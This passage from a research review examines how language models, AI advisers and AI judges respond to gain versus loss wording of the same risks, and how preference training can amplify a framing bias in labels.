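| Chooser | Takes the safe option when winning | Takes the safe option when losing | Consistency |
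|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better average | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Shows a complete reflection effect | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Always picks the safe option | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| A group that splits evenly both times | 50% | 50% | 1 |

The gamble gains 4,000 on average in the winning version and loses 4,000 on average in the losing version, so someone who maximises the average takes it in the first and avoids it in the second. Prospect theory predicts the opposite choices, yet both patterns get a perfect score, while a person who chooses the safe option both times gets zero. That person's choices would have been the consistent ones if the losing version had described the same outcomes as the winning version in different words.

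The last row is relevant to the claim that people are less sensitive to wording than conversational models. The high human score isn't good evidence for that claim, because it may partly reflect disagreement among participants. The human sample was much more divided than repeated answers from any one model, and an even split scores well whatever causes it. When Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory to the clearly stated options, their best estimate was that people's choices between losses were close to random, though the estimate was very imprecise.

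The experiment shows that reasoning models come close to maximising the average payoff. Among the best-known models, the correlation between a model's choices and those of a perfect maximiser was between 0.86 and 1 for reasoning models and below 0.5 for conversational ones, compared with 0.14 for people.

A reasoning model may still have a framing gap in the disease problem. Both programmes have the same average outcome, so the wording could determine the choice for a chooser who cares only about averages. The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of certainty itself, because only one of its three pairs includes a certain outcome.

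To find out what separates the two kinds of model, Ge and colleagues compared openly released models that share an origin but differ in later training. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has a general version and one trained for mathematics. They estimated how strongly each model's choices depend on the values that the fitted theory assigns to the options, from almost zero (random choice) to a ceiling of 1,000.

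| Pair | General version: gains / losses | Version trained for reasoning: gains / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57 / 0.01 | 1,000 / 403 |
| Qwen3-30B | 56 / 0.01 | 726 / 1,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 215 / 121 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

The two general Qwen models chose almost at random between losses, while their counterparts were decisive in both versions. The exact values are unreliable because several are at the limits the researchers set, but the difference is in the same direction in all three pairs. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference.

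The researchers could look more closely at Olmo 3 because its developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. The first stage trains the model to imitate example answers, the second uses DPO, and the third uses reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Neither DPO nor the reinforcement learning had a systematic effect on the fitted values, and the researchers suggest that the first stage creates most of the difference. This hypothesis covers only one family of models and concerns attitudes to winning and losing money, so it can't show that preference training leaves framing gaps unchanged.

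The pairs also do not show whether the training matters by itself or because it leads a model to write out its working before it answers. Asking for an explanation did not settle this. Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to maximising the average, but asking for a mathematical one often moved them part of the way back. The instructions asked for a choice "plus" an explanation, and the researchers did not control which came first, so a model could decide and then justify the decision.

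### A scale, a probability and a vote

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) found that models shifted in the opposite direction from the one expected of people. The study tested seven models on 30 short management problems, five for each of six biases, including framing. Each problem has a control version and a version with an element meant to cause the bias. The model answers by choosing a point on a 7- or 11-step scale. Kraishan averaged ten answers to each version and divided the difference between the averages by the length of the scale, so +1 is the largest possible shift in the direction expected of people and −1 is the largest in the opposite direction.

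The average framing effect was −0.336, or about two steps on the shorter scale and three on the longer one. It was negative in all seven models and statistically significant across the five problems. This large effect is evidence against the idea that models simply copy human biases.

The evidence for a true reversal is still weak. All seven models answered the same five problems, so their agreement could reflect some feature of those problems, and the study had no human participants to confirm that people shift the other way. The "human direction" comes from labels in the benchmark that supplied the problems, and a mistake in those labels would affect every model's result in the same way. Researchers who used a larger selection from that benchmark reported biases in the human direction. Kraishan lists possible reasons for the difference, including the small selection, newer models and the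 use of average shifts instead of single answers, but cannot say which one explains it.

Kraishan mainly tested whether more reasoning reduces bias, requesting limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens and recording how many each model used. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 used more as the limit rose, from none to an average of 620. GPT-5.1 used about 117 whenever reasoning was on, and DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model often exceeded the lowest limit. Within the ranges the models used, the overall size of each model's biases did not reliably fall, and framing bias alone showed no reliable trend. The result covers only fairly short reasoning, with averages of at most about 1,600 tokens per answer.

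In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that writes no text. Jev reads a question and a list of options, assigns each option a probability and selects the most probable one. The researchers gave it the original framing problem and an edited one, each in gain and loss wording and with the options in both orders, and collected 2,000 answers in total.

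| Version | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Change in the gamble's probability under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 97% | +34 points |
| Edited | 100% | 100% | −11 points |

Jev's choices show a framing gap of 3 points on the original problem and none on the edited one. Jev chose the gamble 15 times, always when the gamble was listed first. On the original problem, its probabilities shifted much more than its choices. Its average confidence score fell from about 90% under gain wording to between 16% and 25% under loss wording. With two options, that score is twice the probability of the favoured option, minus one, so the gamble's probability must have risen from around 5% to around 40%.

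In log-odds, this is a shift of roughly 2.5 towards the gamble, compared with 2.2 for the 1981 students. Wording therefore moved Jev's preference about as much as the students', but Jev started so far on the safe side that its choice rarely changed. The match in size may be a coincidence, because the students' figure comes from the share of people who chose each option, while Jev's comes from probabilities inside the model. The shift would still matter to software that uses those probabilities, such as a program that passes a case to a person when the model's probability for its choice is too low.

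The broadest comparison is Wang and Zhang's *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 82 models from 11 families. They asked each model to vote for A or B as if every living person were voting too. Anyone who picks A survives, while anyone who picks B dies if fewer than half of the voters pick B. A is therefore the safe option for the individual, and B is a gamble on how others vote.

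In the first version of the prompt, choosing A means surviving and choosing B can mean dying. In the second, if a majority chooses A, those who chose B die, and if a majority chooses B, everyone survives. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the first version and 68.8% of answers to the second. The three Mistral models never chose B in the first version and always did in the second. In the DeepSeek family, the share choosing B rose by only 10 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

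Wang and Zhang treat the versions as logically equivalent, and the versions do lead to the same outcomes except in an exact tie. But both mention living and dying, so they don't contrast gain wording with loss wording. The first version states that A is safe and only implies that everyone survives if B wins, while the second does the reverse. This resembles the mismatched descriptions that produced the largest gap in DeKay's experiment. The vote shows how much models respond to what a description emphasises, but it can't be used to estimate their framing gap in the disease problem.

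### Why the results disagree

Differences between models cannot fully explain the conflicting results, because some models behaved differently from one study to another. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored as insensitive to framing in Ge and colleagues' experiment, but both showed the reversed effect in Kraishan's. This is probably because one experiment exchanged gains for losses and the other asked for a position on a scale. No one has given the same models both tasks under the same conditions, so this explanation remains an inference from the designs.

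#### Familiar problems

The disease problem appears in many books and articles, so it is probably in models' training data. A model might repeat the majority choices from 1981, which would produce a framing gap, or it might repeat the usual lesson that the two versions are the same and deserve the same answer, which would prevent one. A model's result on this problem therefore doesn't prove whether it would show a framing gap on others.

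Some results fit the first possibility. GPT-3 reversed its choice at the original probability of one in three, but at higher probabilities it took the gamble under both wordings. Jones and Steinhardt suggest that people might do the same, because a gamble that is likely to succeed is nearly safe. In the experiment with cards, most of the remaining gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from one scenario, the outbreak worded in terms of deaths. In that scenario, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 73% of runs and GPT-4o in 66%, compared with at least 96.7% in every other scenario.

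Chandramouli and Gernand note that these models may have recognised the famous problem or reacted to the mention of deaths, but did not test either explanation. Another possible explanation is the problem's wording. The introduction says that the outbreak will "affect" 600 people, and only the loss version makes clear that those who are not saved will die, so a model could reasonably treat the two versions as different situations.

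Recognising the outbreak can't explain all the gaps in that study. Without cards, every model had a gap of at least 23 points in the original scenarios, where only the storm and the wildfire were worded as losses. With cards, GPT-4o-mini chose the safe option least often for the loss-worded reserve fund, at 21%, compared with 44% for the loss-worded outbreak. But all the scenarios keep the classic numbers of 600, 200 and 400, so a model might recognise the pattern even when the topic is new.

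The closest thing to a test of memorisation is Jev's edited problem, where the shift in probability changed direction. This might happen if Jev had learned the human answer to the original, but it is a single comparison, and the two texts may also differ in other ways. In another task from the same study, Jev had to judge whether a person is more likely to have a certain job or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. It was right every time on the well-known version and wrong every time on an edited one. Across 30 more versions, 54% of its answers were wrong. Imperatrice and colleagues conclude that familiar problems can make a model look more reliable than it is, but they do not claim that Jev memorised them. To establish memorisation, researchers would need many pairs of problems that differ only in familiarity, or a model whose training data they can search.

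#### Answer format

Jev gives the clearest evidence that the form of the answer matters. The same 1,000 responses to the original problem yield a gap of 3 points if researchers count choices and a shift of 34 points if they read the probabilities. Experiments that record only A or B could therefore miss a strong effect in a model that already strongly favors one option. This may also be why cards seemed to help some models more than they actually did.

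Researchers do not yet know whether answering on a scale produces different results from choosing between two options. They would need to test Kraishan's problems with two options, or the disease problem with a scale, before they could attribute the reversed effect to the format. They have studied the order of the options more. Ge and colleagues found that it strongly affects conversational models but hardly affects reasoning models, so researchers who always list the safe option first could misread a preference for the first option as caution.

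#### Reasoning before answering

Three of the studies give conflicting evidence on whether reasoning makes a model less sensitive to wording. In the vote, the share choosing B rose from 5.4% to 81.1% between wordings among answers without visible reasoning, but only from 0.3% to 25.4% among answers with it. Wang and Zhang call this comparison exploratory, and the two groups of answers may also come from different models. The pairs of models that Ge and colleagues compared differ in their training as well as in how much they reason.

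Kraishan's comparison is cleaner for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, because it turned reasoning on and off without otherwise changing the models. It found no reliable benefit from reasoning. Kraishan also mentions earlier work by Knipper and colleagues in which two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, were less affected by framing than other models were, but not less affected by other biases.

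None of these experiments tested how reasoning affects a choice between a safe option and a gamble when the outcomes are held fixed. Chandramouli and Gernand had suitable scenarios, and one of their models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, can reason before it answers, but they switched reasoning off so that all six models would respond directly. Rerunning the mirrored scenarios with reasoning switched on would test this directly.

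## How AI judges and advisers rate the same risk in two wordings

In the disease problem, both programmes are described in terms of gains or both in terms of losses, and the model has to pick one. People who ask a chatbot for advice often mention only one plan, such as an operation or an investment, and its chance of success. The model has to judge whether that chance is good enough. The user hasn't said what happens if they turn the plan down, so the model has no certain outcome to compare it with, and the wording can only change how good or bad the plan sounds. This makes the task a form of attribute framing, like judging ground beef that is described by how lean or how fatty it is.

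An AI judge rates responses rather than plans, and may prefer a response for its clarity. Researchers have measured the effect of gain and loss wording on AI advisers in some detail, but most of the evidence about AI judges concerns other cues.

### The same odds, stated as success or failure

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 240 scenarios about health, finance, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. GPT-5 drafted 288 scenarios, and the researchers chose and revised 60 for each of the four areas. Each scenario appears in three wordings at each of four chances of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%), which gives 2,880 prompts. Two people checked that the gain and loss versions described the same decision.

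In one scenario, the user is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup and asks what to do. At the 60% level, the gain version gives "a 60% chance that it will lead to a positive financial outcome" and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not, so the odds are the same in both. A third, neutral version gives the estimated probability of a positive outcome. Zhang and colleagues base their main results on the gain and loss versions because the neutral one still mentions only the good outcome.

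The model reads one version and recommends "yes", "no" or "uncertain". It also scores the plan's risk, its confidence and how strongly its answer supports a concrete course of action, each from 1 to 5. Suppose it answers "uncertain" with a risk score of 3 for the gain version, and "no" with a risk score of 4 for the loss version. The recommendation has changed and the risk score has risen by one point, but the model has not reversed its advice, because a reversal is a switch between "yes" and "no".

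Neither answer is a mistake on its own, because the prompt omits how much the user could make and whether they would break even or lose the whole $8,000 if the outcome is not positive. Description invariance only requires the model to give the same answer to both wordings.

Zhang and colleagues obtained 6,644 complete sets of answers, each from one model about one scenario at one probability. The model's recommendation differed between gain and loss wording in 32.4% of them.

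| Change from gain to loss wording | Sets of answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4,491 | 67.6% |
| "Uncertain" to "no" | 1,301 | 19.6% |
| "Yes" to "uncertain" | 681 | 10.2% |
| "Uncertain" to "yes", or "no" to "uncertain" | 129 | 1.9% |
| Between "yes" and "no" | 42 | 0.6% |

When the answer changed, one of the two answers was "uncertain" 98.1% of the time. Only 0.63% of sets switched between "yes" and "no", so a test that counted only those reversals would have missed nearly all of the changes.

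At least 92% of the changes went against the plan, from "yes" to "uncertain" or from "uncertain" to "no". Loss wording raised rated risk by 0.285 points on average and the models' stated confidence by 0.352 points. Confidence may have risen because the models moved from "uncertain" to a firm "no" almost twice as often as from "yes" to "uncertain".

The size of the effect depended on the odds. The table shows what the user investing in the startup would write at each level of odds, along with the average shift across all scenarios and models.

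| Chance of success | Gain wording | Loss wording | Change in rated risk under loss wording | Change in confidence under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% chance that it will | 80% chance that it will not | +0.535 | +0.794 |
| 40% | 40% chance that it will | 60% chance that it will not | +0.287 | +0.555 |
| 60% | 60% chance that it will | 40% chance that it will not | +0.209 | +0.194 |
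| 80% | 80% chance that it will | 20% chance that it will not | +0.109 | −0.138 |

Loss wording raised rated risk about five times as much when the chance of success was 20% as when it was 80%. The models may be responding to the stated chance of failure rather than to the mere mention of failure, which should have raised rated risk by a similar amount at every probability. When the chance of success is 20%, loss wording states the 80% chance of failure, while gain wording leaves the model to work it out. The changes in confidence suggest that loss wording mostly turns "uncertain" into "no" when the odds of success are poor and "yes" into "uncertain" when they are good, but this is a guess because Zhang and colleagues don't break the recommendations down by probability.

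All seven models rated plans as riskier under loss wording, but some changed their recommendations much more often than others.

| Model | Recommendation changed | Switched between "yes" and "no" | Rise in rated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% | 0.729 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% | 0.282 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% | 0.143 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% | 0.448 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% | 0.069 |
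| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% | 0.195 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% | 0.115 |

GPT-4o-mini is the oldest of these models and raises the average. Without it, the recommendation changed in about 27% of sets. Qwen3-VL, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, had the lowest rate, but wording still changed more than a fifth of its recommendations.

The ranking of the models is less certain than the overall effect. Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and gave them to three models, three times each. The models' recommendations changed between gain and loss wording in 34.2% of comparisons, close to the 36.8% for the original prompts on the same scenarios. When the models received an identical prompt again, their recommendations differed in only 7.1% of comparisons, so random variation explains little of the effect. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed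 its recommendation in 32.0% of the conversational comparisons and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 14.1%, whereas Gemini had the higher rate in the full benchmark. GPT-4o-mini still had the highest rate, at 56.5%.

The researchers also checked whether the risk scores matched what people saw in the models' answers. Three raters read 140 pairs of answers without knowing which wording had produced them, and scored how risky each answer made the plan sound. The average was 3.24 for gain wording and 3.51 for loss wording, and this rise of 0.27 points is close to the one in the models' own scores. The raters also found the answers to loss wording more direct, but not significantly more certain. Their agreement on risk was moderate, at 0.57 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

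An answer may repeat the wording of its prompt, though, and "a 40% chance that it won't pay off" could sound riskier to a human reader too. Some of the 0.27 points may therefore come from the raters' own sensitivity to framing. The raters also didn't answer the prompts themselves, so the benchmark can't show whether people would change their advice more or less often than the models do.

#### "Not" and what the user knows

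The loss versions also differ from the gain versions because they all contain the word "not". In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on questions about law, medicine, finance and robotics, many of them in both plain and negated forms. They found that a model can answer most questions correctly and still almost never get every phrasing of the same question right. In their example, a model agrees both that a user's problem is a question about courts and that it is not. Trouble with negation could therefore explain some of the changed recommendations in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. Loss versions that avoided "not" would help to separate the effect of negation from that of framing, but they aren't easy to write. For example, "a 40% chance of losing money" is not equivalent to a 40% chance of no positive outcome, because the user might break even.

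A model might also have a good reason to respond to the wording. A speaker who mentions failure may be passing on a doubt, as McKenzie and colleagues argue. Here there is only one plan, so a doubt clearly counts against it. The wording came from the researchers' templates, but the model had no way of knowing that. The 32.4% therefore measures how sensitive the advice is to wording, and some of that sensitivity could be reasonable.

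### Why loss wording can push in both directions

These results appear to contradict the experiments on risky choice, where Chandramouli and Gernand found that loss wording pushed models towards the gamble. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, loss wording led models to rate risky plans as worse and shifted their advice towards "no".

Prospect theory shows how both can be true. In the disease problem, loss wording lowers the value of both programmes, but by different amounts.

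| Option | Value under gain wording | Value under loss wording | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 106 | −439 | 545 |
| Gamble | 93 | −418 | 511 |

If ratings follow these values, someone who rates the gamble alone will rate it much lower under loss wording. But someone choosing between the two options will switch to the gamble, because loss wording lowers the value of the safe option even more.

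Loss wording had opposite effects on GPT-4o-mini in the two experiments. The model gambled much more often under loss wording when it had a choice, but when it advised on a single plan, loss wording raised its risk rating more than any other model's. The experiments used different topics, answer formats and temperatures, so this comparison is rough. A cleaner test would give a model the same gamble twice, once by itself and once next to a safe option.

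Loss wording does not consistently make models bolder or more cautious. It doesn't make them bolder when they judge a single risky plan, or more cautious when the other option is a certain loss.

A "no" in the benchmark is also not always the cautious answer. In one scenario, a user who refuses to sign a settlement in a workplace dispute may end up in court, where the result is less predictable. In another, turning down a treatment that the user's doctor recommended leaves a chronic condition untreated. The prompts don't describe these alternatives, so a shift towards "no" shows only that the model has become less favourable to the proposed plan.

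Both sets of results fit a simpler idea, that loss wording counts most against the option it makes sound worst. In the disease problem, that option is the programme under which 400 people will certainly die, and in the advice benchmark it is the only plan described. But this idea is a summary of existing results, and neither experiment was designed to test it.

### Attribute framing on a rating scale

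*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark, tested attribute framing more directly, without asking for a recommendation. It looked for 30 biases in 20 models, using 200 situations that managers might face. In the framing test, the model reads a percentage and then rates something on a seven-point scale. One version gives a favourable figure and the other its unfavourable complement. For example, a manager might read that a supplier delivers 90% of orders on time, or that it delivers 10% late.

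The bias score is the rating under gain wording minus the rating under loss wording, divided by the larger of the two. If a model rates the supplier 5 under gain wording and 3 under loss wording, the score is (5 − 3) / 5 = 0.4. A positive score means the gain wording led to a better rating, as it usually does with people.

The models' average score for framing was 0.41, among the four highest of the 30 biases, while a program that answered at random scored 0.01. Most models scored between 0.35 and 0.53, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.43. The lowest score, 0.10, came from a model with one billion parameters that failed to choose an option in a third of all tests. The effect appeared even though the models could reason freely before choosing.

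A two-point drop gives a higher score when the starting rating is lower. A fall from 7 to 5 gives 0.29, while a fall from 3 to 1 gives 0.67, so a model that rates everything low will appear more biased for the same drop.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, but Zhang and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in newer ones. This makes Kraishan's reversed result harder to explain, because the two studies used problems with a similar format. Model age is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted in the usual direction. Malberg and colleagues' benchmark gives a more reliable picture of the typical direction, because they generated 1,000 framing problems and Kraishan used only five.

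### What changes an AI judge's verdict

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured how often irrelevant cues change an AI judge's choice between two responses. They tested two language models from 2024, five from 2026, and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing text. Jev, which became much less sure of the safe option under loss wording, is one of the typed decision models.

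The researchers started with pairs of responses in which one was known to be better, or at least labelled better in a public dataset. They then changed one thing, such as the order of the responses, and counted how many verdicts changed. Because judges sometimes change their verdict when given the same prompt again, the researchers subtracted the share that changed on repetition. For example, if swapping the responses changes 12% of verdicts and repeating the prompt changes 4%, the bias is 8 percentage points.

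The order of the responses affected newer AI judges much less than older ones. Swapping the responses changed 37% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts and 21% of GPT-4o's beyond chance, but no more than 6% for any of the 2026 language models. Averaged over all the tests, though, the 2026 models were about as biased as GPT-4o or more so, with a bias of 8.6 to 11.3 points compared with GPT-4o's 8.7. All five 2026 models penalised a good response for being padded with extra words, while GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding.

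Turning a language model into a typed decision model can introduce a bias. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse response, Qwen3.8-27B changed about 6% of its verdicts beyond chance. Two typed decision models built on it changed 26% and 27% of theirs.

Emotional tone was the cue most similar to gain and loss wording. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote responses to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful while keeping the answer the same. When the better response had such a tone, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. Tone also affected the 2026 language models.

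The 42% figure doesn't show that judges prefer good news to bad, because it combines the cheerful tone with three unpleasant ones. The rewriting also affected whole responses, whereas "10% die" and "90% survive" differ by a couple of words. The two original responses were equally correct and differed mainly in clarity, so if the emotional version was harder to follow, a judge could reasonably prefer the other one. Some rewritten responses changed almost every language model's verdict and others almost none, so the details of each rewrite seem to matter a great deal.

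The probabilities from the typed decision models suggest that wording is most likely to matter when the judge is unsure. Cues changed 30% of the verdicts that the judge had given with a probability below 60%, but only 3% of those above 90%. These figures exclude tone and invented citations on the better response, which could overturn even confident verdicts. A response recommending the safe option and one recommending the gamble may be equally accurate and well written, making the comparison close enough that even a weak framing effect could decide it.

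A cue can also change a judge's probability without changing its verdict. Four of the cues, including tone and order, moved the typical typed decision model's probability by more than 10 points while leaving its verdict the same on 19% to 24% of prompts. If a developer uses that probability as a training reward, the cue will affect the reward even when the same response wins.

#### Scores and instructions

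Some judges score one response at a time, which is closer to rating the risk of a single plan. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave a previous score. The researchers chose that score at random from values below 4, the threshold for accepting a text.

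Scores fell in seven of the eight models. The average fall was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1, and 0.01 for Llama 3.1 8B, the last too small to distinguish from no effect. Zhang and colleagues found a 0.285-point rise in rated risk on a scale of similar length, a change whose size is within this range. Shifts like these matter most near a threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the texts 22 percentage points less often when it saw a previous score.

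The judge's instructions can also affect its verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used ten questions, with 20 trials each, to compare two instructions that were meant to be equivalent. The majority verdict differed between the instructions on several questions. Only one instruction told the judge to work step by step, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wording. Neither instruction asked which response was worse.

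### Two responses, one risk

None of these experiments tests how an AI judge chooses between a response worded "90% survive" and one worded "10% die", though this is the case that matters most directly for comparison labels. A search of preprints from June 2025 onwards found no such test.

A researcher could easily test an AI judge for framing effects by writing two responses about an operation that differ only in how they word the same risk. The judge would see the pair in both orders, so that a preference for whichever response comes first cancels out. Repeating each prompt would show how often the verdict changes by chance. A judge that treated the wordings as equivalent would choose each about half the time, so a consistent preference for either one would be a framing effect.

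The researcher would also need pairs in which one response is clearly better, and would need to put each phrase in the better response in turn. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests with invented citations, a typical typed decision model was right 66% of the time without a citation, 81% when the worse response had one, and 41% when the better response did. The models avoided the citation in both cases, but a test that put it only in the worse response would have made them look more accurate.

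The adviser results don't predict which wording a judge would prefer. Loss wording makes an operation sound riskier, but a judge could still choose the response that says "10% die" because it states the danger more directly.

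## Whether training passes framing sensitivity on to a policy

Many finished models answer differently when outcomes are worded as gains rather than losses, and developers usually train such models partly on preference labels. But the labels may not have caused the difference, which could instead come from pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, or from the prompt itself.

### Three possible sources

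A model could learn framing sensitivity from pretraining in two ways. People may write more favourably about a plan that saves 200 people than about one under which 400 die, and a model that predicts their words may learn to do the same. It could also learn the effect from textbooks and articles that describe it.

Preference labels could then strengthen or weaken what the model has learned, depending on how raters respond to each wording. Features of the user's prompt other than gain or loss wording can also matter. The prompt may describe one option incompletely, name the psychological effect under study, or require a one-word answer.

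Researchers can separate these sources by changing one and holding the others fixed.

| Possible source | What to change | What to hold fixed | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The base model | Tuning data and test prompts | The gap follows the base model and exists before preference training |
| Preference labels | Which response the labels favour | Base model, training text and test prompts | The gap differs between policies trained on different labels |
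| Prompt at use | Parts of the prompt other than its gain or loss wording | The trained policy | The gap appears or disappears with no further training |

Pretraining and the prompt can also produce framing sensitivity together. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports an experiment with gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. When the prompt did not name the framing effect, the model almost always took the safe option under both gain and loss wording. When the prompt named it, the model took the safe option in 99.4% of answers under gain wording and 37.5% under loss wording. The policy was the same each time, so the prompt produced this gap of about 62 points. But the model could only respond to the name if it had already learned what a framing experiment is, most likely during pretraining.

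The gap was even larger, about 79 points, on invented scenarios unrelated to medicine. If the model had been reproducing memorized percentages from the disease problem, the gap should have been largest on that problem. It may instead have learned a general pattern in which people avoid risk when outcomes are described as gains and take risks when they are described as losses.

The six models that Chandramouli and Gernand tested had large gaps even when the effect wasn't named, so naming it is not always necessary for a large gap. As with Jev, gpt-oss-120B's probabilities could have changed even though the gap in its choices was near zero.

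Comparing finished models from different companies can't separate the three sources, because the models differ in their pretraining text, their labels and much else. Wang and Zhang describe their comparison of 82 models as observational and unable to establish that a training method causes framing sensitivity.

### How optimisation can enlarge a label bias

Training can make a policy more sensitive to wording than the raters were. Suppose a policy can give only two responses, one recommending the safe option and the other the gamble, and gives each half the time before preference training. If a share p of raters prefer the response recommending the safe option, a reward model that fits their labels exactly scores that response ln(p / (1 − p)) points higher than the other.

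Since the best policy multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β), and the starting probabilities here are equal, its odds depend only on the score difference and the penalty strength β:

policy's odds of the safe option = exp(score difference / β) = [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

When β is 1, the policy matches the raters' shares. A β below 1 exaggerates the majority preference, and a β above 1 weakens it. For example, if 72% of raters prefer the safe option, the odds are 72/28, or about 2.57. A β of 0.5 squares the odds to 6.61, so the policy chooses the safe option about 87% of the time.

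The table shows the formula's results for the 1981 shares and the shares from DeKay's complete descriptions, as if both were labels. Each pair of percentages gives the share of safe choices under gain wording, then under loss wording.

| β | 1981 shares | Gap (points) | DeKay's complete descriptions | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.6% / 34.7% | 26.9 | 63.4% / 57.7% | 5.7 |
| 1 (same as raters) | 72.0% / 22.0% | 50.0 | 75.0% / 65.1% | 9.9 |
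| 0.5 | 86.9% / 7.4% | 79.5 | 90.0% / 77.7% | 12.3 |
| 0.2 | 99.1% / 0.2% | 98.9 | 99.6% / 95.8% | 3.8 |

With the 1981 shares, a policy trained with a weaker penalty would almost always give the answer that a moderate majority chose, which is the sure option under gain wording and the gamble under loss wording. At a β of 0.2, it would recommend the gamble to fewer than one user in a hundred under gain wording.

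DeKay's participants mostly chose the safe option under both wordings, so lowering β first widens the gap between the policy's safe-choice shares, then narrows it as both approach 100%. The policy's underlying sensitivity doesn't shrink, because the effect of wording in log-odds is always 1/β times as large as in the labels. At a β of 0.2, it is five times as large.

#### A policy that starts with a preference

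Real policies rarely start out indifferent. If the starting policy already leans one way, its odds multiply the result:

policy's odds = starting odds × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

A cautious policy might start by recommending the safe option 90% of the time under both wordings. Training it on the 1981 labels with a β of 0.5 would move that rate to 98% under gain wording and 42% under loss wording. The gap is about 57 points, compared with 79.5 for the policy that started indifferent.

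The formula also implies that training on labels without a framing effect can preserve a gap the policy already had. Suppose a policy chooses the safe option 80% of the time under gain wording and 40% under loss wording, and 60% of raters prefer that option under either wording. With a β of 0.5, training raises the policy's shares to 90% and 60%. The gap falls from 40 points to 30 because both shares rise, but the odds of choosing the safe option are still six times higher under gain wording. A framing gap in a trained policy is therefore weak evidence of a gap in its labels.

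#### When the calculation fails

Like a reward model, a real policy gets limited training on risky choices, so it may remain far from the best policy. It can also choose among a vast number of responses. A response that explains both plans clearly but recommends neither might score highest, and then the framing of the two recommendations would have little influence. If the reward model doesn't use the wording, it fits an average of the two sets of labels and passes no framing gap on to the policy.

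Values of β can't be compared directly across projects, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Developers who rescale rewards during training therefore change how strongly the policy exaggerates the labels, even if they keep β the same.

The formula fails in a different way when all the labels for a prompt agree, as happens when there is only one label or an AI judge always gives the same verdict. The share is then 0% or 100%, the ideal score difference is infinite, and the best policy always gives the winning response, no matter how large β is. In practice, only limited training and what the model learns from other prompts keep the policy from reaching that extreme.

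### Where trained models' biases come from

In 2023, training after pretraining looked like the main cause of human-like biases. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with versions tuned to follow instructions, some of which were also trained with human feedback. One test was for the certainty effect, people's tendency to favour a sure outcome more than its probability warrants.

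In one version, the model chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. In the other, the chances are 80% and 100%. Under standard decision theory, multiplying both probabilities by four should not change which option is better, but people often switch to the $3,000 once it is certain. The bias score is the increase in the share choosing the $3,000 option from the first version to the second, so a rise from 20% to 60% would score 0.40.

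| Base model | Score | Tuned version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (DaVinci) | 0.00 | DaVinci-002, instruction tuning | 0.24 |
| GPT-3 (DaVinci) | 0.00 | DaVinci-003, instruction tuning and human feedback | 0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | Mistral-Instruct | 0.29 |
| T5 | 0.09 | Flan-T5 | 0.17 |

All the tuned versions scored higher, although the difference for T5 was not statistically significant. Tuned models were also more likely to judge an argument by whether its conclusion was believable. Results were mixed for a third bias, in which adding an inferior option influences a choice between two products.

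The base models may have scored low partly because they had trouble with the question format. When the researchers first showed the Mistral base model a few unrelated choices, such as one between a white and a black shirt, its score for the certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as Mistral-Instruct's. Tuning may therefore have revealed a tendency that was already there. But the other base models' scores stayed low. The researchers also measured choices differently, using probabilities for base models and written answers for tuned models, though a small check that used the same method for both gave similar results.

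Only the increase from 0.24 to 0.67 in the table bears on human feedback, and OpenAI has not published every difference between those models. The certainty effect concerns the appeal of a sure outcome, which the disease problem also relies on, but it isn't a framing effect because its two pairs of options have different probabilities.

#### Swapping the tuning data

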